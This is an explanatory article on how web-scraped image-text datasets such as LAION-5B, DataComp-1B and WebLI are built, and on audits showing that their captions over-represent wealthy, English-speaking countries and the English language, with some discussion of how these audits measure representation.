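# Geographic and linguistic imbalance in image-text training data, and its effect on model accuracy across cultures

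## How image-text training sets are made and how their balance is measured

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes in both images and text. People use these models to sort photographs, find a picture from a written description, or ask what is in a camera's view. The models learn from image-text pairs, which are pictures from the web joined to captions, usually taken from the description in the web page's code. The largest collections hold billions of pairs, and when a caption names a place, that place is usually in one of a few large economies. Models trained on these collections also tend to do worse on pictures from poorer countries and poorer homes. The geographic imbalance may well cause this gap in accuracy, but counting captions cannot show that it does. Even the counts depend on how the data was assembled and what it was compared with.

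### From a web page to a training set

If a tourist photographs a charcoal stove at a market in Nairobi and posts the picture on a travel blog, a crawler has to find the blog before the picture can end up in a training set. Most open collections start from Common Crawl, an organisation that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot of around 3 billion pages about once a month. An image tag in a page's code gives the picture's address and, if the site's owner filled it in, an "alt text", which is a short description for screen readers to read aloud and search engines to index. The stove's alt text might be "Charcoal stove at a market in Nairobi, Kenya". The picture and its alt text make a candidate pair, and pictures without alt text are dropped.

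*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the remaining steps for the best-known open collection. A language detector sorts the captions into English, another language, or no clear language (mostly names of products and places). Some 300 small rented computers download the pictures. The pipeline then drops pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image, along with files that look redundant, oversized or malicious. Finally, an alignment filter uses an existing model, OpenAI's CLIP, to score how well each caption matches its picture, and removes low-scoring pairs. This filter removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates, and it matters a good deal for languages other than English.

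In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) give a count at nearly every stage of a similar pipeline. They extracted about 88 billion distinct pairs of image addresses and alt text from Common Crawl's snapshots of 2014 to 2022. They tried to download roughly 40 billion of the images and got 16.8 billion. Filters for obscene or threatening text and for explicit images removed 19%, which left 13.6 billion. They then removed near-copies of images in the standard test sets, because training on them would inflate a model's test scores. That left 13.1 billion, from which they randomly sampled 12.8 billion for the final pool. They also blurred faces.

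DataComp is a competition in which every entrant trains the same model with the same computing budget, and only the choice of data differs. The organisers' best selection from the pool, DataComp-1B, holds 1.4 billion image-text pairs, about one for every twelve images they downloaded.

Neither pipeline checks which country a picture comes from, but both still select by country in effect, because a picture of a stove, for example, is included only if someone took it, put it on a page that a crawler reached, and described it in words that pass the filters.

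### The main collections

LAION, a non-profit research organisation, distributes LAION-5B as a list of links and captions, so users have to download the pictures themselves. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse material, and LAION withdrew the collection. LAION (2024) then released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after matching the links against lists from child-protection organisations and removing 2,236 of them. Re-LAION-5B contains no new links, so a count of the countries in it also describes most of the original collection.

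Google built three of the other collections. *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes one of them, Conceptual Captions 12M. Its smaller predecessor replaced the names of people and places with general words such as "actor". The newer set masks only the names of people, so it keeps the place names needed to count countries. "Zanzibar", for example, never occurs in the older captions but occurs 1,138 times in the newer ones.

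Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced WebLI, a far larger and multilingual set, in *PaLI*. They trained their model on only the top-scoring tenth, about 1 billion pairs.

*WIT* (Srinivasan, Raman and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset built from Wikipedia. The text for each image comes from up to three places: the caption under the picture in an article, the description on the picture's Wikimedia page, and the alt text. The alt text was the least useful, since it was usually just the file name. The team started with Wikipedia pages in 279 languages and kept only the 108 languages with at least 12,000 examples.

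CLIP's own training set is also called WIT, for WebImageText. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered its 400 million pairs by looking for text that contained one of 500,000 search terms. The core of that list was every word occurring at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, which therefore influenced what CLIP learned. OpenAI released the model but kept the data private, and the makers of LAION-5B and DataComp-1B then used CLIP's scores to decide which pairs to keep.

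| Collection | Made by | Drawn from | Size | Caption languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | LAION | Common Crawl | 5.85 billion pairs | English 2.32 billion; over 100 others 2.26 billion; no clear language 1.27 billion |
| Re-LAION-5B | LAION | LAION-5B | 5.5 billion pairs | As LAION-5B |
| DataComp pool | University-led group | Common Crawl | 12.8 billion pairs | Any |
| DataComp-1B | Same group | DataComp pool | 1.4 billion pairs | English |
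| Conceptual Captions 12M | Google | The web | 12.4 million pairs | English |
| WebLI | Google | The web | 10 billion images, 12 billion alt texts | 109 languages |
| Wikipedia-based WIT | Google | Wikipedia | 11.5 million images, 37.6 million examples | 108 languages |

### Contrastive training and zero-shot classification

CLIP is a contrastive model with two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for a caption. Training adjusts both encoders so that a picture and its own caption get similar lists. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. At each step the model receives a batch of N pairs and must distinguish the N real pairings from the N² − N wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which makes over a billion wrong pairings per step.

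A batch of three is enough to see the arithmetic. Take the picture of the stove and three captions, with invented similarities: 0.32 for "Charcoal stove at a market in Nairobi, Kenya", 0.25 for "Metal bucket for the garden" and 0.10 for "Beach at sunset". The training procedure divides each similarity s by a temperature τ, which starts at 0.07 for CLIP, and converts the results into probabilities:

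p(caption) = exp(s/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(s/τ) over all captions in the batch

The three captions get probabilities of 71%, 26% and 3%. The penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the true caption's probability, is 0.34. If an adjustment to the encoders changes the similarities to 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, the true caption's probability rises to 97% and the penalty falls to 0.03. Training also repeats the calculation in the other direction, comparing one caption with all the pictures. SigLIP, the later variant that Pouget, Beyer and colleagues studied in *No Filter* (2024), works on the same principle but treats every pairing as a separate yes-or-no question.

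A charcoal stove looks rather like a bucket, and a model learns to distinguish the two only if its training data includes enough pictures of such stoves with "stove" in the caption. This is the most obvious way uneven data could lead to uneven accuracy.

Once trained, the model can label pictures in a test it hasn't practiced on, which is called zero-shot classification. The tester writes each possible label as a caption ("A photo of a stove", "A photo of a bucket"), and the model picks the label whose caption is most similar to the picture. If a picture of a stove scores 0.24 for the stove caption and 0.26 for the bucket caption, the model wrongly labels it a bucket. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of the test's 1.28 million training examples.

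The wording of a label affects a model's accuracy. Putting the label in a short sentence instead of using it alone raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. A label alone can be ambiguous; "crane", for example, could mean a bird or a machine. Wording also complicates tests that use pictures from many cultures. Someone has to choose the labels, often in English, and a model may answer wrongly because the picture is unfamiliar or because the label fits it badly.

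### Imbalance by country, by language and by cultural domain

"Western bias" in training data covers at least three quantities, though people often speak of it as one. Audits can count image-text pairs by country, by language or by cultural domain (a field of culture such as food, clothing, festivals, landmarks or sport). A tourist's photo of a stove in Kenya, captioned in English, would count toward Kenya in the first audit, English in the second and food in the third. If a million more tourists posted photos of elephants at sunset with "Kenya" in the caption, Kenya's share would rise steeply, but the collection would contain no more Swahili and no more pictures of Kenyan kitchens or weddings.

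The three tend to vary together. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, found that South America accounts for 1.8% of the English captions that name a place and 26.4% of the Spanish ones. Some things hardly appear outside their own language. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, give the examples of *kiji*, Japan's national bird, and *yalı*, a style of Turkish waterside house, which they would not expect to find among the English pairs that CLIP scores highest.

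Because of this overlap, if an experiment only adds foreign-language pairs, any gain could come from the words or from the pictures. Machine translation can partly separate the two effects. Pouget and colleagues used three versions of WebLI: only the pairs with English captions, the worldwide data in its original languages, and the same worldwide data with every caption translated into English. Comparing the two worldwide versions isolates the effect of language. Comparing the English-only version with the translated one roughly isolates the effect of where the pictures come from, though translation loses some of the original meaning.

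Countries that appear more often in a dataset do not always have more varied images. In Re-LAION, Norway appears more often than Mexico, but Basu and colleagues measured less variety in its images. The Norwegian images mostly show mountains, views and bridges, while the Mexican ones cover subjects as different as policing and migration.

Image files rarely include a reliable location and web addresses are misleading, so Basu and colleagues used captions to identify the country. In each of the three English-caption collections they examined, over half of the captions include no place name, so a country's share is calculated only from the captions that do. A tourist writes "Nairobi, Kenya" because she is away from home, while a resident who posts a picture of her own kitchen probably does not mention the city. If that is the usual pattern, caption audits count visitors' pictures of Kenya more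 completely than residents' pictures.

### Under-represented compared with what?

Whether a country is under-represented depends on the reference distribution, meaning the shares against which its share of the data is compared. Suppose a hypothetical country has 2% of the world's people, 1% of its internet users and 0.5% of its roads, and accounts for 1% of the road captions that name a place. Its share of the captions is half its share of population, equal to its share of internet users and twice its share of roads, so it is under-represented only relative to population.

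Population, internet users and real-world object counts are baselines for different questions about balance. Population suits the view that a model should serve people equally wherever they live. The number of internet users is better for checking whether the crawl reflects who is online. Object counts show whether the training images include the world's roads or houses in the proportions in which they exist. None of these baselines shows how many pictures a model needs to recognise a country's roads reliably, since reliability may depend more on the absolute number of pictures than on the country's share.

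Basu and colleagues used real-world counts as the baseline for eight kinds of object. They call a country over-represented if its share of the captions is at least 1.5 times its real share, and under-represented if it is less than two-thirds of it. Schwöbel and colleagues, whose work on language models suggested the method, had used a stricter factor of 3, which would flag fewer countries. The results vary widely by object. In the English part of Re-LAION, 56.2% of countries are under-represented for mountains and only 4.9% for islands. Some of this variation must come from the real-world measures. The team's sources include lists of countries by number of households and length of roads, which are close to the objects being counted. They also include lists by average elevation and length of coastline, which are less direct, since a country with a long coastline does not necessarily have many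 beaches.

Another approach, which needs no threshold, is to find which of several references the data resembles most. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, compares two rankings of countries, such as by number of captions and by population. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Because it uses only ranks, it doesn't measure how far the first country is ahead of the second. For the English part of Re-LAION, Basu and colleagues found a ρ of 0.84 with nominal GDP (a country's total economic output), 0.34 with internet users and 0.26 with population. A country's rank in the captions therefore follows the size of its economy far more closely than its population or number of internet users.

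### Two test sets with known origins

Measuring a model's accuracy by country requires pictures with a recorded origin, and two sets of such pictures recur in the research. One is described in *The Dollar Street Dataset*, by Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, which packages 38,479 photographs of 289 household items and subjects, taken in 404 homes in 63 countries for the Swedish foundation Gapminder. Each photograph is labeled with the family's country and monthly income, which ranges from $26.99 to $19,671. The number of photographs per country is not proportional to population, with 4,704 from India and 45 from Canada.

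For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people to photograph 40 kinds of common object. The resulting 61,940 pictures are spread almost evenly over six world regions, but three or four countries supply most of each region's pictures. A model's GeoDE score for Africa therefore mostly reflects its accuracy on pictures from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa.

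## Which countries appear in training captions

Before CLIP, most image models learned from photographs that people had sorted under labels, and the best-known public sets were ImageNet and Open Images. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, estimated the country of each photograph from the surrounding text and data about its web address. They could place only about 2 million of Open Images' 9 million pictures. Of those, more than 32% were American, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%. China supplied 1% and India 2%. They could place a smaller proportion of ImageNet's pictures, of which about 45% were American, 1% Chinese and 2.1% Indian.

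Shankar and colleagues also examined the errors of models trained on these sets. They asked workers in Hyderabad to find web pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities, and a model trained on ImageNet tended to label the men "chain mail". When the team mapped which parts of the pictures the model relied on, the map highlighted the face in every case they examined, though the clothing might seem the more likely cause of the error. The workers had used web search, which depends partly on image classifiers, so the pictures that are hardest for models to classify may have been missing from the test.

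### From a caption to a country

Later auditors could use captions as a clue for billions of pictures. Basu and colleagues began their audit, published in February 2026, with 20 everyday words. Nine are buildings and rooms (house, apartment, bedroom, kitchen, toilet, living room, office, hotel, shop) and six are landscapes (mountain, hill, lake, beach, island, valley). The others are car, road, jewellery, wedding dress and flag. The researchers left out broad categories such as food and festivals, whose contents differ between cultures, so the audit covers where common things appear but provides little information about cultural domains. For each word, they sampled up to a million captions containing it from the English part of Re-LAION, from DataComp-1B and from Conceptual Captions 12M.

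One of the captions is "Four Bedroom House In Ntinda For Rent". Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, first extracts the place name, "Ntinda". A program then looks up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a public database of places and their countries. Finally, the model processes the caption again with those matches and assigns a country, here Uganda. This second pass helps with a name like Cambridge, which could be in England or the United States, and with a word like "buffalo", which usually means the animal.

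The model is instructed to answer "no" when a caption names only a continent or a vague region such as the Caribbean, so a picture captioned "Sunset in Africa" isn't counted for any country. If people write "Africa" in captions for African pictures but "France" or "Italy" for European ones, this rule lowers Africa's share somewhat.

Basu and colleagues tested the method on three sets of text. They labelled 5,000 real LAION captions by hand. They made another 57,000 captions by taking every GeoNames place with at least 10,000 inhabitants and substituting its name into a real caption. The third set was 1,665 Wikipedia sentences that mention cities in ten countries with small economies, including Botswana, Tajikistan and Tuvalu. Each cell in the table gives precision, the fraction of country assignments that were correct, followed by recall, the fraction of texts with a country for which the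 method found it.

| Method | Real captions | Swapped-in places | Small economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for any listed place name | 0.90 / 0.28 | 0.24 / 0.80 | 0.13 / 0.81 |
| Standard name tagger (spaCy) | 0.76 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.49 / 0.21 |
| Geoparsepy, an older place-finding tool | 0.80 / 0.67 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.67 / 0.65 |
| Gemini alone | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.95 / 0.91 |
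| Gemini with the GeoNames lookup | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.91 | 0.95 / 0.91 |

The captions with swapped-in places overstate the final method's accuracy, because the method looks names up in the same database that supplied the answers. On the real captions, which are a fairer test, about one in eleven country assignments is wrong. That error rate is too low to produce a tenfold difference between continents. It could still distort the figure for a small country, since even a tiny fraction of American captions wrongly assigned to that country might outnumber the captions that actually refer to it.

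A picture captioned with the word "house" may show only the family inside. To remove such pictures, Basu and colleagues had crowd workers mark whether the object was visible in roughly 600 pictures per word, with three workers checking each picture. They then trained a small classifier on these answers, using CLIP's representations of the pictures. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.88, compared with 0.69 for CLIP used directly. The method may be circular, because if CLIP represents an unfamiliar kind of kitchen badly, the classifier may discard pictures of it and lower the count for that country. The team guarded against this by drawing the workers' pictures from many world regions and all four World Bank income groups. They also tested the classifier on five countries absent from its training data (China, Chile, New Zealand, the Philippines and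 Spain), but none of these is among the poorest.

### The shares

Across the three collections, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48.0% of the captions that name a place. Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, accounts for 3.8%, and South America for 1.8%. The percentages for each continent in each collection, averaged over the 20 words, are as follows.

| Continent | Re-LAION, English | DataComp-1B | Conceptual Captions 12M |
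|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 33.6 | 36.9 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 39.2 | 28.6 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 17.4 | 22.0 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| South America | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

In Re-LAION, 15 countries account for 77.2% of the captions that name a place. The figure is 74.0% for DataComp-1B and 70.8% for Conceptual Captions 12M, and 12 of the top 15 countries are the same in all three. Re-LAION and DataComp-1B resemble each other partly because both come from Common Crawl and passed through a CLIP filter. The agreement with Conceptual Captions 12M is stronger evidence of a wider pattern, since Google gathered that set with its own crawler. These results apply only to English captions. In the Spanish, Greek, Hindi and Japanese captions that Basu and colleagues sampled, the leading countries are mostly those where people speak the language.

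South America and Africa generally have larger shares of the landscapes than of the homes, a difference the averages don't show. In Re-LAION, South America has 4.1% of the flags and 3.5% of the mountains but 0.2% of the kitchens and 0.4% of the bedrooms, toilets and living rooms. Africa has 6.4% of the flags and 5.7% of the mountains but only 1.7% of the kitchens and 1.8% of the toilets, though its lowest share is for lakes, at 1.3%. A model trained on this collection therefore gets relatively far more examples of the Andes than of Peruvian kitchens, at least with captions that identify the place. Recognition tests mostly use household objects, so the low figures for homes are the relevant ones.

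### Shares compared with real-world counts

Basu and colleagues test representation by dividing a country's share of captions by its real-world share. They compare the ratio with two cut-offs, two-thirds for under-representation and 1.5 for over-representation. A country with 0.6% of the world's households and 0.3% of the house captions that name a place would have a ratio of 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, so it would be under-represented. With 0.5% of the captions, its ratio would be 0.83 and it would be neither under- nor over-represented. With 0.9%, its ratio would be 1.5 and it would be over-represented.

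The next table shows the proxy used for each object's real share and, for Re-LAION, the percentage of countries above and below the cut-offs.

| Object | Stand-in for the real share | Under-represented | Over-represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | Number of households | 47.5 | 14.5 |
| Hotel | UN tourism statistics | 37.3 | 21.0 |
| Road | Length of the road network | 23.9 | 38.0 |
| Car | Motor vehicles per person | 47.1 | 21.1 |
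| Beach | Length of coastline | 39.1 | 36.9 |
| Mountain | Average elevation | 56.2 | 14.1 |
| Island | Number of islands | 4.9 | 42.9 |
| Jewellery | Value of jewellery exports | 14.1 | 70.8 |

Average elevation is a poor measure of how many mountains a country has because it ignores the country's size. Bhutan's average is several times that of the United States, so converting elevations to shares of a world total implies that Bhutan should appear in several times as many mountain captions. Vehicles per person also ignores size, and would give San Marino a larger share of the world's cars than India. Measures like these give every country a moderate share, but captions are heavily concentrated in a few countries, so most of the others will almost inevitably seem underrepresented.

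Jewellery is distorted in the opposite direction. A few trading centres export most of the world's jewellery, so most countries have an expected share close to zero, and a few captions are enough to make them "over-represented". Exports also show where firms sell jewellery from, which may be far from where people wear it. The 70.8% therefore probably reflects the jewellery trade more than the captions. Islands have a similar problem, because a few northern countries have a very large share of the world's total.

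Households and road length are the most convincing stand-ins, but they give different results. Three times as many countries are under-represented as over-represented when measured by households, while more countries are over-represented than under-represented when measured by road length. The percentages also count every country equally, so Tuvalu has the same weight as India. Across objects, the United States is consistently over-represented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti are often under-represented.

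### More pictures and more varied pictures

Basu and colleagues measured the variety of each country's pictures with the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different items a set is worth. The calculation starts from a table of the similarities between every two pictures in a set of N, based on CLIP's representations. Dividing the table by N and taking its eigenvalues gives N numbers, λ₁ to λ_N, that add up to 1 and describe how the set divides into distinct kinds of picture. The score is then

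Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Four identical pictures have eigenvalues of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and a score of 1, while four completely different pictures have eigenvalues of ¼ each and a score of 4. Two pictures with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of about 1.4, so the second picture adds about 0.4 to the score, compared with 1 for a completely different picture.

In Re-LAION, sets of more than 100 pictures of one object from one country have an average diversity score of 9.2, which means they are about as varied as nine completely different pictures. Shops are the most varied, at 16.4, while kitchens and bedrooms score 4.6.

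Countries with more pictures tend to have more varied ones, but the link is loose and depends on the subject. The rank correlation averages 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp-1B. It is 0.93 for valleys in Re-LAION, 0.28 for houses and offices, and −0.29 for toilets in DataComp-1B. In the Re-LAION sample, Norway's 715 road pictures have a diversity score of only 8.8, compared with 14.0 for Mexico's 274.

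Some of the variety in Mexico's images comes from people and cars that happen to be in the frame, so the score does not prove that the collection covers more kinds of Mexican road. The score can also be too low. If CLIP cannot tell two unfamiliar styles of kitchen apart, it will give them similar representations, and a varied set will score as repetitive. Even so, the Norwegian case suggests that adding pictures until a country reaches a target share is a risky way to correct an imbalance, because the extra pictures may be several hundred more views of the same fjords.

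### A second audit, with fixed rules

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, carried out a simpler audit of DataComp-1B, Conceptual Captions 12M, the English part of the Wikipedia-based WIT, RedCaps (pictures and captions from Reddit) and COYO-700M (another collection drawn from Common Crawl). They used a program with no language model, which compares the caption and any accompanying text with a list of 3,413 entries. The list is made up of country names in ten languages and scripts, 83 words for nationalities such as "Japanese", and 294 city entries. A country gets 4 points for its name, 3 for a nationality word and 2 for a city. The program assigns the caption to the country with the most points and discards ties.

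The program gives Kenya 6 points for "Charcoal stove at a market in Nairobi, Kenya" and correctly assigns the caption to Kenya. It gives France 3 points and Japan 2 for "French bakery in Tokyo", so it wrongly assigns that caption to France. Others can easily inspect and repeat a rule like this, but it cannot use context, and it misses any place not on the list, so it would not count the house in Ntinda.

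The United States comes first in four of the five collections, with 13.6% of the assigned captions in DataComp-1B, 14.6% in WIT, 16.3% in COYO-700M and 21.2% in RedCaps. These shares are much lower than expected from the 33.6% that Basu and colleagues report for North America in DataComp-1B. This is probably partly because Americans writing for other Americans name a town or state and leave out the country. Gemini can identify "Ohio" as American, but the list has no entries for states and few for towns. The two audits also sampled differently, since only one started from 20 chosen words. Both show the same broad concentration. In the fixed-rule audit, Europe, North America and Oceania together have 60.9% to 76.5% of the assigned captions, depending on the collection.

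In Conceptual Captions 12M, Iceland comes first with 10.2%, just ahead of the United States with 10.0%, although Iceland has only about 400,000 inhabitants. Nayeem and Rafiei suggest that repeated content or a quirk of the collection's sources may be responsible. But Basu and colleagues analysed the same collection and found that the United States and the United Kingdom were the most common countries, so the rules for matching captions to countries are a more likely cause than the pictures.

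The list includes German country names, and the German name for Iceland is "Island". The program converts everything to lower case before matching. Unless someone removed that entry, every English caption containing the word "island" gives Iceland 4 points. "Tropical island at sunset" would be assigned to Iceland, and so would "Long Island, New York", by 4 points to 2. "An island in Greece" would tie and be excluded. The published description mentions a filter for ambiguous city names but none for ambiguous country names. Gemini, which processes the whole caption, would treat "island" as an ordinary noun. This explanation is an inference from the rules, and the fact that Iceland leads in only one of the five collections counts against it, since the same list was used for all five.

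Some counts are also very small. In RedCaps, Canada, China, Germany and India are among the countries with only two captions each, so one more caption would raise any of their shares by half. The audit's figures for the leading countries in the larger collections are more reliable than its ranking of countries lower down.

### Total output and income per person

In both audits, a country's presence in captions is linked to its wealth, and the size of its whole economy fits the pattern better than income per person. Basu and colleagues write on their project page that "a small number of high-income countries" dominate the data, which is true of the top three. But high income per person is not enough to put a small country such as Luxembourg near the top. India has low income per person but one of the world's largest economies, and it ranks above the United Kingdom in the fixed-rule count of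 Conceptual Captions 12M, with 7.6% against 5.9%.

The correlations in the first audit are hard to reconcile. For Re-LAION, the correlation is 0.84 with nominal GDP but only 0.26 with population and 0.22 with GDP per person. For DataComp-1B, the three figures are 0.81, 0.32 and 0.27. GDP is population multiplied by GDP per person, so a quantity that tracks GDP this closely should normally track at least one of the two factors. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the Re-LAION figures could all be true only if population and GDP per person had a correlation of around −0.84, but the two are only weakly correlated.

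The symbol ρ usually stands for Spearman's rank correlation, but Basu and colleagues name Spearman only when they compare frequency with variety. Their GDP figures make more sense as ordinary correlations of the raw numbers, in which the largest countries count the most. The United States has the biggest economy and the most captions, which raises the correlation with GDP. China and India have the most people and internet users but comparatively few English captions, which lowers the correlations with population and internet users.

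The 0.84 correlation probably reflects a few very large economies, and is weak evidence about the order of the other countries. The result for "house" also fits this reading. Its correlation with GDP is only 0.28, while 13 of the 20 words reach at least 0.8. Europe supplies 60.8% of Re-LAION's house captions and North America 22.0%, and the example Basu and colleagues print is an advertisement for a "4 bed detached house" in Rochester, England. If British estate agents wrote much of that text, Britain would have more house captions than the United States despite its much smaller economy, which would sharply lower a correlation of raw numbers. A rank correlation would barely change if the two countries swapped places at the top.

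Nayeem and Rafiei compared each country's share of captions with its share of GDP, leaving out countries with fewer than a million people. The rank correlation averages 0.778 over the five collections, from 0.735 in RedCaps to 0.823 in WIT. It is still 0.744 in a WIT sample balanced between French, German, Spanish and Japanese. They also fitted lines on logarithmic scales to see how much of the variation between countries each indicator accounts for. On average, GDP accounts for 61%, tourist arrivals for 35%, population for 25%, GDP per person for 21% and the percentage of people online for 11%.

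A country's population and income per person are each moderately linked to its number of captions, and their product, GDP, is strongly linked to it. Adding GDP per person to a model that already includes GDP raises the explained variation only from 61.4% to 61.7%, which implies that doubling either population or income per person, with the other unchanged, goes with roughly the same increase in captions. Two countries with equal GDP would then have similar numbers of captions even if one had ten times the population, and that poorer country would have about a tenth as many captions per inhabitant.

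The correlation covers only countries with at least one assigned caption, because zero has no logarithm. That leaves 146 countries for WIT, 74 for Conceptual Captions 12M and 30 for RedCaps. It does not explain why large economies appear more often. GDP may be a proxy for the number of shops, hotels and estate agents that put pictures online and have a commercial reason to describe them.

### Captions that name no place

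The main weakness of any caption count is that it cannot use captions that name no place. These make up 55.1% of Basu and colleagues' sample from Re-LAION, 57.6% from DataComp-1B and 58.0% from Conceptual Captions 12M. The share varies widely by subject. In Re-LAION, only 12.8% of captions with "island" and 16.8% of those with "hotel" lack a place, but 83.0% of those with "kitchen" and 87.9% of those with "toilet" do. Hotel owners need to tell customers where the hotel is, while someone who posts "Kitchen and dining space" has no need to give a location.

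Captions thus mostly name a place when the location was worth mentioning, and those pictures may come from a different mix of countries than the rest. Africa has 3.7% of the Re-LAION captions that name a place, which is about 1.7% of all captions. For its true share to reach 18%, close to its share of the world's people, roughly 30% of the captions that name no place would have to belong to African pictures, eight times the rate among those that do. That is hard to believe for English text from the web, so it is fairly safe to conclude that Africa is under-represented relative to its population. A true share of 2% or 6% is quite possible, and we cannot tell from the captions which is closer. The uncertainty is much greater for kitchens and toilets.

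When a caption names no place, the picture itself might show which country it came from. Basu and colleagues tested this with GeoCLIP, a model that guesses where a photograph was taken. It named the right country for 60% of their hill pictures and 55% of their road pictures, but for only 20% of kitchens and 19% of toilets. They could check its guesses only on pictures whose captions already named a place. They didn't use commercial models, which do better, because running them on this many pictures would cost too much.

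## Which languages appear, and what filtering removes

The country counts so far come almost entirely from English captions. When Google crawled the web for images paired with text, about two-thirds of the pairs came from pages in other languages. Several of the most widely used collections leave out nearly all such pairs, so part of the imbalance arises after the crawl, when the people building a collection choose which pairs to keep.

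### Languages in a crawl of 100 billion pairs

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) describes that crawl, WebLI-100B. At the time, it was ten times the size of any other reported image-text collection. The team removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter by language or quality, so the mix of languages should be close to what Google's crawler finds.

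The table gives the published shares for nine languages and the number of pairs each share implies. The speaker numbers are rounded common estimates that include second-language speakers.

| Language | Share of pairs | Pairs | Speakers | Pairs per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.4% | 35.4 billion | 1.5 billion | 24 |
| Japanese | 8.8% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 70 |
| Hindi | 0.267% | 267 million | 600 million | 0.4 |
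| Hebrew | 0.240% | 240 million | 9 million | 27 |
| Bengali | 0.113% | 113 million | 280 million | 0.4 |
| Filipino | 0.111% | 111 million | 85 million | 1.3 |
| Swahili | 0.046% | 46 million | 85 million | 0.5 |
| Telugu | 0.036% | 36 million | 95 million | 0.4 |
| Maori | 0.001% | 1 million | 0.2 million | 5 |

Wang and colleagues class the last seven as low-resource languages, meaning that they have little digital text. Together they make up 0.8% of the crawl, or 814 million pairs, although roughly a billion people speak at least one of them. English and 27 other languages account for 94.5%. All remaining languages combined, including Urdu, Tamil and Amharic, make up less than 5%.

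"Low-resource" is a loose label, since Hebrew has slightly more pairs per speaker than English, and Maori has about ten times as many per speaker as Hindi. But the total number of pairs may matter more for training. Hindi has 267 million pairs, two-thirds as many as OpenAI used to train the original CLIP, while Maori has only about a million. Few developers train on 100 billion pairs, though. A collection the size of DataComp-1B with the same language shares would contain 3.7 million Hindi pairs and 14,000 Maori ones.

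The shares are based on the language tag in each web page's code. Wang and colleagues preferred the tag to a language detector because detectors make mistakes on messy web text. But the tag describes the page rather than the caption, so an English caption on a Swahili news site counts as Swahili. And if the owner of a Telugu site uses an English template without changing the language setting, the page counts as English.

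Language detectors make mistakes. Among the example captions in Nguyen and colleagues' paper, their detector classed "PURPLE AZALEAS UP CLOSE" as Cantonese and a Romanian advertisement for a bed as Catalan. The choice of detector also changes the totals. When Gadre and colleagues ran two common detectors on DataComp's raw pool, fastText classed 49% of the captions as English and cld3 only 20%. Nguyen and colleagues' detector classed about 31% as English in a sample of the same pool. Google's 35.4% is therefore best read as "about a third".

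About 40% of the pairs in LAION-5B have English captions, but the pairs had already passed an alignment filter, so the figure is weaker evidence about the web itself. For web pages in general, with or without pictures, the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) puts English at nearly half of all addresses. It adds that languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. The two figures need not match, because one counts image-text pairs and the other counts page addresses, and a single shop page may hold dozens of pictures. English makes up between a third and a half of the total in all of these counts, while fewer than one person in five speaks it.

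### Caption language and country

Captions in different languages mention different parts of the world. Basu and colleagues took up to 100,000 captions per object word in each of four languages from the multilingual part of Re-LAION. South America accounts for 26.4% of the places mentioned in the Spanish captions but only 1.8% in the English ones. In all four languages, the countries mentioned most often are largely those where people speak the language, with Japan first in the Japanese captions.

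Adding captions in another language does not make their geographic distribution match that of its speakers. Europe still has the largest share of the Spanish captions, at 40.9%, although South America has more than four times as many Spanish speakers as Spain. Some of those captions presumably describe Paris or Rome, since people use their own language to write about places they visit.

These figures depend on machine translation. Basu and colleagues translated each caption into English with NLLB, a translation model that covers about 200 languages, before looking for a place name. A mistranslation can remove that name. For example, if the model translated "Casa en La Paz" as "House in peace", the caption would not be counted for Bolivia.

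Nguyen and colleagues tested a smaller version of NLLB by translating 100,000 captions into English and then back into the language their detector had identified. The average similarity between the result and the original was 0.63, where 1 means the same meaning. Bengali scored 0.88 and Russian 0.86, but Marathi scored 0.27, Latvian 0.23 and Karachay-Balkar, a language of the Caucasus, almost zero. Some of the lowest scores may come from detection errors, since a caption wrongly identified as Karachay-Balkar would be translated back into a language it was never written in.

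Place names probably survive translation better than the rest of a caption. In Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the Turkish "Alcatras Hapisanesi" became "The Alcatras Prison", and a Chinese caption about a school trip kept "Waiheke island" even though the detector had classed the caption as German. Such errors could shift South America's 26.4% by some percentage points, but they could hardly explain a fifteenfold difference.

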